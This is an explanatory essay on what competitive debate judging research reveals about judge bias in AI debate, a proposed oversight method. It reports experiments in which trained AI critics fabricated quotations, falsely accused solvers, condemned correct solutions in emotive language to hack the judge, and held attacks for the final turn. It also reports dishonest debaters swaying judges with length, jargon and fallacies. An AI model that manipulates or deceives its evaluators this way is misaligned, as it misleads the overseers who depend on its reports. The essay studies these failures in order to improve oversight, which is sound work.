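# What competitive debate judging shows about judge bias in AI debate

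## How tournament debates and AI debates are judged

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot easily answer. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge, who may be a person or another model, decides which won. Proponents hope that the true answer is easier to defend, so that a judge who could not have found it alone can still recognise it after a good argument. But a bias towards longer speeches or more familiar conclusions could lead the judge to choose the false answer.

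Competitive student debate has relied on human judges, also called adjudicators, for decades. Students argue for sides they did not choose, and judges decide who argued best. Tournaments keep records of who spoke, who judged and who won, and researchers have used these records to study how judges err. Their findings are relevant to AI debate, although the job of a tournament judge differs somewhat from that of an AI debate judge.

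### A British Parliamentary round

The World Universities Debating Championships use the British Parliamentary format. Senior judges wrote down the format's rules in the *Debating and Judging Manual*, compiled for the 2015 championship in Malaysia.

Fifteen minutes before a round, the organisers announce the motion, for instance "This House would invade North Korea", and a draw that gives every team a room and a position. Two teams of two speak for the motion and two against it. Partners may prepare only with each other. The eight debaters then give one seven-minute speech each, alternating between the sides. Except in the first and last minutes of a speech, opponents may offer "points of information", interjections of up to fifteen seconds, which the speaker can take or decline. The opening team on each side sets out a case. The closing team must add its own arguments without contradicting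 the opening team, so every team competes with the other team on its side as well as with its opponents.

The debaters then leave, and a panel of judges has fifteen minutes to rank the four teams without ties, by consensus if possible and otherwise by vote. The chair fills in the ballot with the ranking and a score from 50 to 100 for each speaker. An average speech at the championship should get 75, and most scores fall between the high 60s and the low 80s. The scores must be consistent with the ranking, so if the winning pair has a total of 156 points, the second-place pair can have at most 155.

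Teams earn three team points for finishing first in a round, two for second, one for third and none for fourth. Speaker points do not decide the round, but they break ties between teams with equal team points and determine the individual prizes. In the 2015 edition, 48 teams advance from nine preliminary rounds to the main knockout stage. A judge who scores everyone in the room two points too low therefore does not change the result of that round but may still keep a team out of the knockout stage.

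Teams win by being "persuasive with respect to the burdens" their side is trying to prove, within the rules. A burden is whatever a side has to show for its case to succeed. On a motion to put law-abiding citizens first for vaccination in major epidemics, for example, the teams in favour have to defend that priority only in major epidemics. Persuasiveness comes from "the number of plausible reasons" behind an argument, together with the clarity and force of the explanation. The manual treats these as one quality, so judges should give no credit for a well-phrased sentence that contains no reason, or for a reason they could not follow.

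To keep personal taste out of the result, judges must imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter", someone who follows the news closely, lacks specialist knowledge and comes to the motion without an opinion. The compilers admit that this voter is "quite unlike most, or perhaps any, real world people". The idea has still survived a major overhaul of the manual, which WUDC, the championship's own organisation, dates to 2021. WUDC credits the latest edition to the 2026 adjudication team. The 2025 handbook of debateUP, a Spanish-language university league, draws on the overhauled text and keeps the four teams, the seven-minute speeches and a chapter on the average informed voter.

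Judges also may not answer arguments on the debaters' behalf. A claim that no opponent rebuts stays in the debate with whatever weight it had, which may be little if the claim is seriously implausible. Judges should also set aside specialist knowledge. In the manual's example, a judge who knows the details of Iraqi troop movements should assess a speech about them as if they did not.

### A policy round

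In policy debate, a format used in American high schools and colleges, a two-person affirmative team debates a two-person negative team. A former high school debater describes the format's structure in the 2026 post *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*. Each of the four speakers first gives a "constructive" speech, which lasts eight minutes in high school and nine in college, and then takes questions from an opponent for three minutes. Four "rebuttals" of five or six minutes follow, in which nobody may introduce a new argument. The sides switch order for the rebuttals, so the affirmative, which has the burden of proof, speaks both first and last in the round.

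A round takes about 90 minutes. Many debaters speak at around 300 words a minute to fit in as many arguments and quotations as they can. Judges usually take notes in a "flow", with one column per speech, so they can see which arguments went unanswered. A preliminary round often has a single judge, who names the winning team on a ballot, gives each speaker points (commonly out of 30) and may add a written reason for the decision. Teams are ranked first by wins, and speaker points help to separate teams with equal records.

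Ethan Elasky, who debated in the related Lincoln-Douglas format and now works on AI debate, commented under the post that competition has left little fixed in both tournament formats except the two sides, the speech times and the announced resolution. He added that debaters often do not argue about the resolution at all. This is one insider's account, but it suggests how far debaters will go to find whatever judges reward.

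### An AI debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed AI debate as a game between two agents. Both agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. Each agent tries only to maximise its chance of winning, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. One possible instruction to the judge is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

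"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. Strong debaters do not need to discuss other considerations, such as beaches or prices, because each will have steered towards the argument most likely to win. The one line of argument they followed is therefore evidence about all the lines they could have followed. A debater that abandons its line for a new one concedes. Tournament judges, by contrast, weigh everything that each team contributed.

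The agents learn by debating copies of themselves, a method called self-play that programs have also used to learn Go. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues regarded this as an empirical question to be answered separately for each setting.

Testing the claim requires questions with known answers, and experimenters usually assign each debater an answer to defend instead of letting the debaters choose. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few lay people know well. In one pair, the true statement was that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s constrained an existing market, and the false one was that it focused on exploratory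 research.

Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. In each round, both wrote at the same time and saw only the earlier rounds. The researchers swapped the order of the arguments, which turned 100 pairs into 200 debates. A judge picked a statement and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, read the debate, and then picked again.

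The human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic. The improvement is real, but random guessing between the two options would have been right 50% of the time.

Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters on the verdicts. In the full proposal the verdict becomes a reward, as it does in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team had one model both write a solution to a mathematics problem and criticise it, while a smaller model judged. The team did not assign the solver a false answer, so its solution could be right or wrong. The critic earned its reward when the judge decided against the solver.

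The judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, and training then pushed the model towards responses that had earned higher rewards. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to check the judge, not to set rewards. A bias that would lose someone a round in a tournament would, in this training, change how the AI debater argues from then on.

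### Consultancy, the usual comparison

A judge who finds the truth after a debate might also have found it after listening to one expert, so researchers measure what the opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy. In consultancy, a single AI or person argues for an assigned answer, which may be true or false, and no opponent replies. The judge can usually ask the consultant questions.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the consultancy baseline as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful. Consultancy makes this danger explicit by assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

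The debaters and judges were people, twelve of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories that the judge could not read, but debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. A consultant had twice the text allowance of a single debater, so the judge received the same amount of argument per round in both formats. Judges picked the true answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

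Debate and consultancy also led judges to wrong verdicts for different reasons. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the expert had obscured the relevant evidence. More skilled experts should therefore make judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. However, Michael and colleagues found no difference between the two methods when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. *Confirmation bias* (2025) does support the prediction about consultancy. It describes a comparison of language models in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

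*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites several experiments in which debate beat consultancy when the consultant had the wrong answer half of the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this condition may make consultancy look worse than it is, because it forces a model to defend answers it would never have given.

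They used "open" consultancy instead, where the model works out its own answer and then defends it. Their debates added a critic that was free to agree or disagree. On coding and logic problems, debate still did better with three of five pairings of debater and judge, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, and made no difference with the other two. Forced lying therefore does not fully explain debate's advantage over consultancy.

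### Better arguments and true answers

A tournament judge decides which team argued better for its randomly assigned side. The motion about North Korea has no answer key, and even if it had one, the judge shouldn't use it, because the team that argues better should win even if it has the weaker side. An AI debate judge is supposed to find the true answer. If a dishonest debater argues brilliantly and an honest one argues clumsily, a tournament judge should vote for the dishonest debater, but an AI debate judge who does so has failed.

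Michael and colleagues wrote this difference into their scoring. A debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer, whether true or false. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. A judge who continues twice and ends 80% sure of the correct answer scores about −0.42. Ending at 20% after the same number of rounds gives about −2.42. A tournament cannot score its judges in this way because it has no correct answer from which to read off p.

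Tournament data can therefore show disagreement, when judges who heard the same round rank it differently, and favouritism, when some kinds of speaker or argument do better than they should with some kinds of judge, but not accuracy. Average points alone cannot establish favouritism, because a group of speakers with lower points may have been marked down unfairly or may have spoken less well. David Africa, who has won and judged major parliamentary tournaments, commented under the policy debate post that AI researchers can learn more from such formats about how debate fails than about its potential. The lack of an answer key in tournaments is a good reason to agree with him.

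In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) pointed out that AI debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth, so nobody can measure whether it worked on them. They proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. The false answer has to be plausible, the debaters have to know more than the judge, and the judge needs some facts to check. Experimenters also have to remove human giveaways, such as the extra time it takes to invent a lie. Every figure for judge accuracy comes from questions like these, and its value for the questions people really want answered depends on how similarly judges perform on the two kinds.

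### Systematic bias and random error

Judges make different kinds of errors, which call for different remedies. Random error has no consistent direction, so combining several judges' votes reduces it. If each judge picks the true answer in 70 of every 100 debates, and the judges' mistakes are independent, the majority of three judges is right about 78 times in 100, and the majority of nine about 90 times.

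A judge who always votes for the longer speech is also right 70% of the time if the honest debater happens to speak longer in 70 of 100 debates. But nine judges with this habit all make the same 30 mistakes, so their majority verdict is still right only 70 times. This is systematic bias, an error that pushes verdicts in a predictable direction and that adding more verdicts does not remove.

Irving and Askell note that majority voting turns weakly good judgment into strong judgment but makes weakly bad judgment worse. If nine judges vote independently and each has a 40% chance of being right about a debate, the majority is right about 27% of the time.

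Both judges are 70% accurate, so accuracy alone does not distinguish them, but a dishonest debater can exploit only the one who favours length. If the debater writes more, that judge will make more than 30 mistakes. The other judge's mistakes follow no pattern that the debater could exploit.

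## When a judging bias helps the false answer win

A systematic bias does not always favour the false answer. If both debaters know that the judge likes long speeches, both can write long ones, and neither gets ahead. The danger to AI debate comes from biases that a debater can exploit and that help the dishonest side more. Three questions pick these out from the many biases that researchers have found among tournament judges:

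- Can a debater trigger the bias at will?
- Does it survive in a written exchange between AIs?
- Is it more useful to the dishonest debater than to the honest one?

Training will reinforce a debater's habit of writing at length or using technical vocabulary if that habit wins debates. A judge who marks more harshly before lunch also makes mistakes, but debaters can't learn to exploit that bias because they don't choose the time of the round.

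Many tournament biases depend on things a transcript leaves out, such as a speaker's accent. Text also removes some giveaways that would help the honest side, such as tone of voice and eye contact, which Irving and Askell worried about. But some effects of delivery have written equivalents. When Kenton and colleagues trained critics against a deliberately weakened judge, the critics put their claims in bold and capital letters.

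### The same tricks on both sides

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same trick helps a dishonest debater more than an honest one. They generated a plain debate about each of four detective stories, in which one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. They then had a model rewrite the arguments and rebuttals of one side, sometimes the honest one and sometimes the dishonest one. Each rewrite exploited people's tendency to be swayed by one of four things: the facts that come first, length, jargon, or fallacies such as the false dilemma. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit.

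The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone, since only 72 to 76 people judged each style. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that swung at least one of six language models, so ordinary padding or jargon may well have less effect.

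Readers of the plain debates named the real culprit 51% of the time. By a rough calculation from the paper's totals, this rose to about 60% when only the honest side had rewritten speeches and fell to about 43% when only the dishonest side had them. The nearly equal gains suggest that the effects might cancel if both sides had rewritten speeches, but the experiment included no such debates.

### A simple model

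A small formula shows what unequal gains would do. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented unless a source is named:

log-odds that the honest debater wins = t + b_h − b_d

Here t is the advantage of having the truth to defend, b_h is what the honest debater gains from the judge's bias, and b_d is what the dishonest debater gains. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An honest debater who wins 70% of the time has odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33, and log-odds of about 0.85. A 50% win rate has log-odds of zero. With t = 0.85, the model gives these results:

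| Who gains from the bias | Log-odds | Honest debater wins |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.85 | 70% |
| Only the dishonest side, by 0.6 | 0.25 | 56% |
| Only the dishonest side, by 1.0 | −0.15 | 46% |
| Both sides, by the same amount | 0.85 | 70% |

The false answer wins more than half the time once the dishonest debater's extra gain exceeds t. Liu and colleagues estimated the effect of their rewriting at 0.37 in log-odds, which would lower a 70% win rate to 62%. This effect was enough to put the false answer ahead in their own debates, because readers of the plain versions were right only about half the time, so t was close to zero.

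The false answer can even win more often than the true one. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, 72% were right about the easiest story and only 29% about the hardest. Each story kept the same speaking order, so part of this gap may come from who spoke first. But on some questions, the evidence a judge finds most striking supports the false answer.

The last row of the table is also a little too reassuring. If both debaters pad their speeches, the judge may miss the one point that settles the question, and t will shrink.

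### Tricks that only one side can use

Both debaters can use jargon, but some tricks are open only to a debater willing to say false things. Suppose the judge prefers confident speakers and the true answer is "the trials are mixed, but the drug probably helps a little". The dishonest debater can declare that the drug is useless. If the honest debater matches that confidence by replying that the drug certainly works, the reply is also false and gives the opponent a real mistake to attack. A judge's preference for simple explanations creates the same problem whenever the true explanation is complicated.

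The clearest case is a judge that believes fabrications, because an honest critic has no equivalent tactic. With a weakened judge, the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained routinely made up quotations from the solver or falsely accused it of misreading the question, and the judge was easily swayed.

The debaters' roles can also make the gains unequal. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play both a proposer, which solved competition mathematics problems, and a critic. The critic was always better off if the judge rejected the solution, so it learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. Such language doesn't mislead the judge when the solution is wrong, but the proposer's solutions kept improving during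 training, so the critic was increasingly often the dishonest debater.

Pointing out an opponent's trick helps only if the judge then discounts it. Of the people who judged rewritten debates for Liu and colleagues, 30% correctly identified the side with the biased style. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% among the other judges. The question came after the verdict, so some of them may have called a side biased because they had already voted against it. Even if spotting the style made these judges less likely to choose that side, it did not help them find the culprit, because that side was honest about half of the time. They were right 52% of the time, and the other judges 51%.

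Some biases help the honest debater. In the story of a missing necklace, judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, while those who relied on something else were right in 4 of 16. Heel marks were a clue to the culprit, but many judges who focused on opportunity suspected a colonel with large pockets. A bias toward physical evidence would have helped here, but not in the easiest story, where judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

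### Debate as an amplifier

Debaters that train against a judge will get better at whatever wins. Irving and Askell argued in 2019 that debate therefore amplifies the judge's qualities, good or bad. A judge who can check a fact but does not know where to look does better when an honest debater shows them where. So does a judge who has a prejudice but will drop it once somebody exposes it. A judge who welcomes anything that confirms the prejudice does worse, because the best way to win is then to appeal to the prejudice.

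If this is right, debate should work with judges above some threshold of ability and fail with judges below it. Irving and Askell called this threshold model "only intuition". They wrote that the range between failure and success could be very wide, or that the threshold could differ so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them. They did not know whether people were above or below the threshold.

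The formula above can produce such a threshold. Suppose greater debating skill multiplies every term by the same factor. With t = 0.85 and b_d = 0.6, multiplying everything by four raises the honest debater's win rate from 56% to 73%. With b_d = 1.0, it lowers the win rate from 46% to 35%. Two judges who look similar with unskilled debaters can therefore differ widely with skilled ones. Real training may not raise both terms at the same rate. If debaters learn to exploit the judge faster than they learn to make true arguments, a judge could start above the threshold and end below it. Irving and Askell warned against testing judges with debaters picked at random, because the honest side might win only because its opponents had not yet learned to lie well.

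Experiments with language models have found that getting better at winning can make the winning answer more or less likely to be correct. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described work by Akbir Khan, Dan Valentine and John Hughes in which judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning. The debaters had a text that the judge could not see, and the researchers prompted them instead of training them. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) picked the most convincing of up to 20 attempts at a coding problem. When the judge saw only the solution, picking from more attempts produced solutions that won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect, although the experiment covered only ten problems.

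*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported something close to a threshold. Debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of task and model pair. It made no clear difference in code or mathematics for the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B. The judge gpt-oss-20B gained from debate in mathematics but not in code, which fits the suggestion that the threshold varies with the question. That gain is doubtful, though, because the judge scored 0.746 out of 1 after a full debate and 0.750 after reading the solution with no further argument.

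Stronger judges were also vulnerable. Qwen3.5-35B gained from debate, but its recall, roughly the share of cases it identified correctly, fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspected that judges were often accepting the critic's opinion without checking it. Michael objected in the comments that a debate isn't adversarial if the critic is free to agree with the solution. The same trust would do more harm if the critic always had to attack the solution.

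The evidence on human judges is still mixed. In the study by Carro and colleagues, human judges improved after debates, while weaker AI judges did not. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate than with consultancy, even when they had strong prior beliefs. But readers of the plain detective debates did no better than chance. Neither Carro's team nor Liu's trained the debaters against the judges, so their results cannot show what effect that training would have. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out research plans for the UK AI Security Institute, lists "good human input" among the conditions debate still needs.

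### Are tournaments a useful model?

Debate tournaments could give AI researchers a record of how debaters exploit judges, and perhaps rules for stopping them. In 2026, commenters on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* disagreed mainly about whether those rules are worth borrowing.

A former policy debater wrote the post in response to work by Wells and colleagues. In one version of their experiment, the critic spoke twice and learned to call a solution correct in its first speech, then attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The debater saw an answer in the rules of policy debate, which ban new arguments in the rebuttals and let the affirmative speak last. Cross-examination gives an opponent another chance to expose errors and bad citations. The debater argued that AI researchers should at least use these rules as reference designs, because decades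 of competition have refined them.

David Africa sees tournaments mainly as a guide to what can go wrong, and Ethan Elasky sided with him. Both have run AI debate experiments. Africa gave the example of debaters who misuse buzzwords and speak very fast because judges reward it. He also doubted that tournament rules would transfer to AI debate, which relies on self-play. More roles and rules would make it harder to analyse and might weaken it. Unlike students, AI debaters are also too eager to agree with each other, and training them to be aggressive might spoil their behaviour elsewhere.

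Elasky's main objection was theoretical. AI debaters are meant to follow a single line through an argument too large to write out, whereas a tournament team must present its whole case in its opening speeches. Requiring a complete case would limit debate to the complexity class MA, which consists of problems whose solutions can be written out in full and checked quickly using a randomised procedure.

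This objection matters less for current experiments, in which debaters mostly write short, complete texts. Elasky relayed a remark by the researcher Beth Barnes that practical debates might take this form at first. Africa's concern about self-play also looks manageable. Kenton and colleagues trained a single model in two unequal roles, although they had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. Their critic didn't need an aggressive persona either. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. The reward alone had made it combative, so Africa's question about how such a model would behave outside debates remains open.

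The former policy debater's remedy does not fit the problem that prompted it very well. The post described a critic that saved its most valuable point for last, but Wells and colleagues found spurious critiques in emotive language that the weak judge seemed unable to resist. A ban on new arguments works only if someone enforces it, and in a tournament the judge does. Wells and colleagues also attributed the problem to the critic having no incentive to be honest, which a change of speaking order would not fix.

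Rules that software can enforce look more promising. In early experiments without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic's speeches grew until it won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words, backed by penalties, restored the balance. Speech limits are among the most basic tournament rules, so this result supports the former policy debater's general approach. There is less support for adding speeches. Elasky and colleagues found no measurable loss when they removed the rebuttals from debates between untrained models, and Kenton and colleagues found that an extra reply helped only when they had weakened the judge.

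The two sides ended up closer than they began. The former policy debater accepted that competition distorts tournament formats too, and that researchers may have learned all they can from these games. Elasky proposed a restriction on late arguments that closely resembles the policy debate rule. The post's author also suggested comparing a tournament-style protocol with a simpler one under self-play. That would be a fair test, but nobody in the exchange reported running it.

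## Judging substance apart from presentation

Tournament judges are supposed to reward arguments, not performance. The manual of the world university championship, for instance, allows no credit for a well-phrased sentence that contains no reason. AI debate could borrow experienced judges' methods if they can keep to such a rule. Otherwise, a dishonest AI debater may be able to win by writing better than its opponent.

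Most of the direct evidence comes from old, fairly small studies of American college debate ballots, on which judges recorded both a verdict and their opinion of each speaker.

### Tournament ballots

For *Variables That Affect Success in Debate*, Shelton (1983) collected ballots from 42 rounds of a large national tournament at Northwestern University. Each judge voted for a team and rated every speaker from 1 (poor) to 5 (superior) in six categories. The table gives the average ratings of speakers on winning and losing teams. The t-statistic measures each gap relative to chance variation.

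| Category | Winners | Losers | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 4.43 | 3.96 | 3.92 |
| Reasoning | 4.36 | 3.90 | 3.54 |
| Refutation | 4.20 | 3.75 | 3.46 |
| Organisation | 4.17 | 3.95 | 1.83 |
| Evidence | 4.17 | 3.94 | 1.77 |
| Delivery | 4.19 | 4.27 | 0.73 |

The losing speakers had slightly better delivery, though a gap that small could easily be chance. Winners led clearly in analysis, reasoning and refutation. Shelton also counted organisation and evidence as significant, but the t-statistics for both fall short of the usual two-sided threshold of about 1.97. A formula based on all six ratings correctly classified 65% of the speakers as winners or losers, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

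The same judges rated the teams and decided the rounds, and a judge who has just voted for a team may rate its reasoning higher as a result. Shelton cites a finding by Burgoon that debaters rated highly in one category tended to be rated highly in the other five, which is what such a halo effect would produce. The effect did not appear in the delivery ratings in Shelton's own sample, so these judges do seem to have rated delivery separately from the result. But both groups averaged above 4 out of 5 for delivery. Small differences may not matter among speakers this fluent, and the ballots don't show what happens when one side speaks unclearly.

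In some of the earlier research that Shelton reviews, presentation carried more weight. Burgoon found that all six categories were about equally related to the percentage of rounds a debater won. Giffin tallied the criteria that judges applied in each debate. Delivery received 14.65% of the total weight and clear, concise wording another 5.29%, so by their own account the judges gave about a fifth of their consideration to presentation.

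Communication researchers have also tested whether fast speech, large amounts of evidence and heavy use of jargon each correlate with tournament success. They predicted that all three would, but their data supported none of the predictions. The finding on speed is still consistent with David Africa's complaint that debaters speak very fast because judges reward it. If judges reward speed, every serious competitor will learn to speak fast, and speed will no longer separate winners from losers.

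Evidence about speaker points is weaker still. Shelton cites a review of written judging philosophies from the National Debate Tournament, in which only a few judges said they generally gave low points to debaters who "spread" (speak very fast). These are judges' own descriptions of their scoring, which may differ from the points they gave.

There is some reason to distrust such accounts. Andy Hume, who has judged three finals of the world championship, argued in the Monash Debating Review that judges at top parliamentary tournaments had almost stopped mentioning "manner", the debaters' term for style of delivery, citing it only when a speaker made a serious mistake or the decision was very close. Hume thought they still rewarded good manner and punished bad manner, but "they just seldom choose to do so explicitly".

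Hume attributed judges' silence about style partly to oral adjudication, in which judges explain the result to the debaters in person. The world championship adopted it in 1999. Judges find it easier to cite and defend an argument than an impression of someone's style, so they cite arguments. If the impression influenced the vote anyway, the debaters can't question it.

The debaters adapted to the reasons they heard. According to Hume, speakers became much faster over about two decades, packed more material into each speech and made fewer jokes. Hume acknowledged that most comparisons across decades are anecdotal. Lelia Glass and Colin Etnire (Monash Debating Review, 2012) had no quantitative data either. They drew on videos of American parliamentary rounds and Etnire's experience as a debater and judge, and argued that teams win partly by sounding authoritative and making their opponents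 look muddled.

Lay judges may be more open about the influence of style. DebateUS's *What do lay judges vote on?*, an informal review of ballots on a coaching site, lists three usual grounds for their decisions: the truth of the resolution, skill in debating and skill in speaking.

This evidence is thin for an activity that produces thousands of verdicts a year. Shelton's finding on delivery rests on 42 ballots, about half of the 82 that the two sampled rounds could have supplied. The null results on speed and jargon come from competitors who had already adapted to their judges.

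### Content and wording in public debates

Ballot ratings depend on how each judge separates delivery from reasoning. *Winning on the Merits* (Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2017) tried to separate them statistically, using transcripts of 118 debates from Intelligence Squared U.S., a public series in which experts argue about policy. Members of the live audience, who are not trained judges, vote before and after each debate, and the side that gains more votes wins.

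Wang and colleagues divided each transcript into stretches on a single topic, with about 14 topics per debate. They counted features of the language, such as pronouns, questions, numbers, hedges and emotional words. One statistical model predicted the winner from these features alone. A second model also labelled each topic strong or weak for each side, and could treat the same feature differently depending on the label. In a debate on the death penalty, for example, it labelled the execution of innocent people as strong for the abolitionists and weak for their opponents, although both sides used logical phrasing to discuss it.

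The researchers tested the models on each debate in turn after training them on the other 117. The model that included topic strength picked the winner in 87 debates (73.7%), and the model that used language alone did so in 78 (66.1%). Predictions from applause and laughter alone were right 58.5% of the time. Always picking the side in favour of the motion would have been right 51% of the time.

The gap between 66% and 74% does not isolate the contribution of content, because nobody measured the strength of the topics independently. For a new debate, the model estimates which topics are strong from the way the speakers talk about them, so its measure of content still depends on wording.

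Wang and colleagues got better evidence by having three people rate the topics in 20 of the debates without knowing who had won. Among topics coherent enough to rate, they judged 44.4% strong for the winning side and 30.1% strong for the losing side. The raters often disagreed (their agreement scored 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but all three found more strong topics on the winning sides.

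These transcripts offer little support for the idea that confident wording wins. In the model, words expressing certainty were among the features linked to weak topics, and hedges were linked to both strong and weak topics. Strong topics had words that were more concrete, more formal and less emotionally intense. But transcripts leave out tone of voice, so a speaker may have sounded much more confident than the words suggest.

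The larger difficulty for AI debate is that a "strong" topic here means a persuasive one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gory details of a murder might be a strong topic for supporters of the death penalty, even though they have little bearing on whether the policy works. When winners changed the subject, they moved to a topic that was strong for their side 61.4% of the time, compared with 53.6% for losers. A dishonest AI debater could also switch to persuasive topics while writing in plain prose, so a judge who ignored style completely would still be vulnerable.

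### Changing the presentation of known facts

An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by using questions with known answers and varying how one side presents the same facts. Liu and colleagues did this with their detective stories.

Liu and colleagues made two versions of each change for each side of each story, which gave 64 altered debates alongside the four plain ones. In every debate, each side gave three speeches, first laying out facts from the story, then accusing its suspect, then rebutting the other side. Only the altered side's accusation and rebuttal changed between versions of a story. The researchers told the debaters not to invent facts or bring in outside evidence.

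The researchers recruited 400 people online and offered a 50-cent bonus for naming the real culprit. They dropped 31 who failed a question about the story or read faster than 400 words a minute. Of the remaining 369, 72 had read a plain debate and 297 had read an altered one.

| Change | What the altered side did | Shift towards that side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to a fact from its opening speech | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
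| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Restated ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | Added another reason, with supporting facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The experiment gives good evidence that the changes worked as a group, but no reliable ranking among them.

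The changes also differ in how much they altered the substance of the speeches. The longer speeches contained another relevant reason, so a reader who found them more convincing was not necessarily mistaken. Under the world championship's rules, judges should credit an additional plausible reason. The fallacies changed the reasoning. Jargon came closest to changing only the wording, and its estimate of 7.2 points is compatible with no effect.

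The pooled estimate of 8.6 points also assumes that altered speeches help both sides equally, which the experiment did not establish. Readers chose the side that spoke first 66.9% of the time when that side had the altered speeches and 49.7% of the time when its opponent had them. The estimate is half of this gap. But readers of the plain debates chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. Compared with those debates, altering the first side's speeches had no visible benefit, while altering the second side's had a large one. Only 72 readers saw the plain debates, so this difference could be noise.

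Readers were poor at noticing the changes. While 49% of those who read a plain debate reported seeing some biased style, only slightly more, 55%, of those who read an altered debate did. Of the readers of altered debates, 30% identified the altered side, but only 11% named the right kind of change. Length was the easiest change to recognise, but even then only 21% identified both the side and the change. Experience of judging debates did not clearly improve accuracy.

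Confidence was not a sign of accuracy either. Readers who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Each additional point of confidence was associated with 19% higher odds of choosing the altered side, although the interval around that estimate barely excludes no effect. Giving confident judges more weight would therefore have been a poor remedy in this experiment.

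The reasons readers gave would not have revealed the influence of style. Of those who read an altered debate and explained their verdict, 62% had chosen the altered side. The figure was 69% among those who cited physical evidence and 67% among those who cited a suspect's opportunity. These readers explained their decisions by citing heel marks and alibis, much as Hume's judges cited arguments. Only two of the eight readers who cited an inconsistency in the story chose the altered side, but eight people are too few to support a conclusion.

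The screening by six language models may have inflated the overall effect. Liu and colleagues kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away from it. But a debater could also draft several speeches, test them on a model and deliver the one that worked, so the estimate may be quite suitable for that kind of opponent.

Liu and colleagues also told the debaters which styles to use. A debater that learned its style from verdicts might never adopt jargon or false dilemmas, or it might find something more effective than either.

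### Length and style with LLM judges

LLM judges have similar weaknesses. Liu and colleagues cite Saito and colleagues (2023), who found that these judges can favour longer responses even when the extra text adds no quality. They also cite Thakur and colleagues (2025) for the broader point that presentation affects LLM judges' decisions.

The six models that screened the detective debates provide some newer evidence. GPT-5.4 named the real culprit after the plain debates about the necklace and about a missing quarterback, but switched to the innocent suspect in all 16 altered debates where the dishonest side had the new speeches. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the real culprit in every version of the quarterback debate.

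Speech length produced some of the largest swings in results. Two of the six models solved the necklace case from the plain debate. When the honest side had longer speeches, four models solved it in one version and five in the other. When the dishonest side had longer speeches, one model solved it in one version and none in the other.

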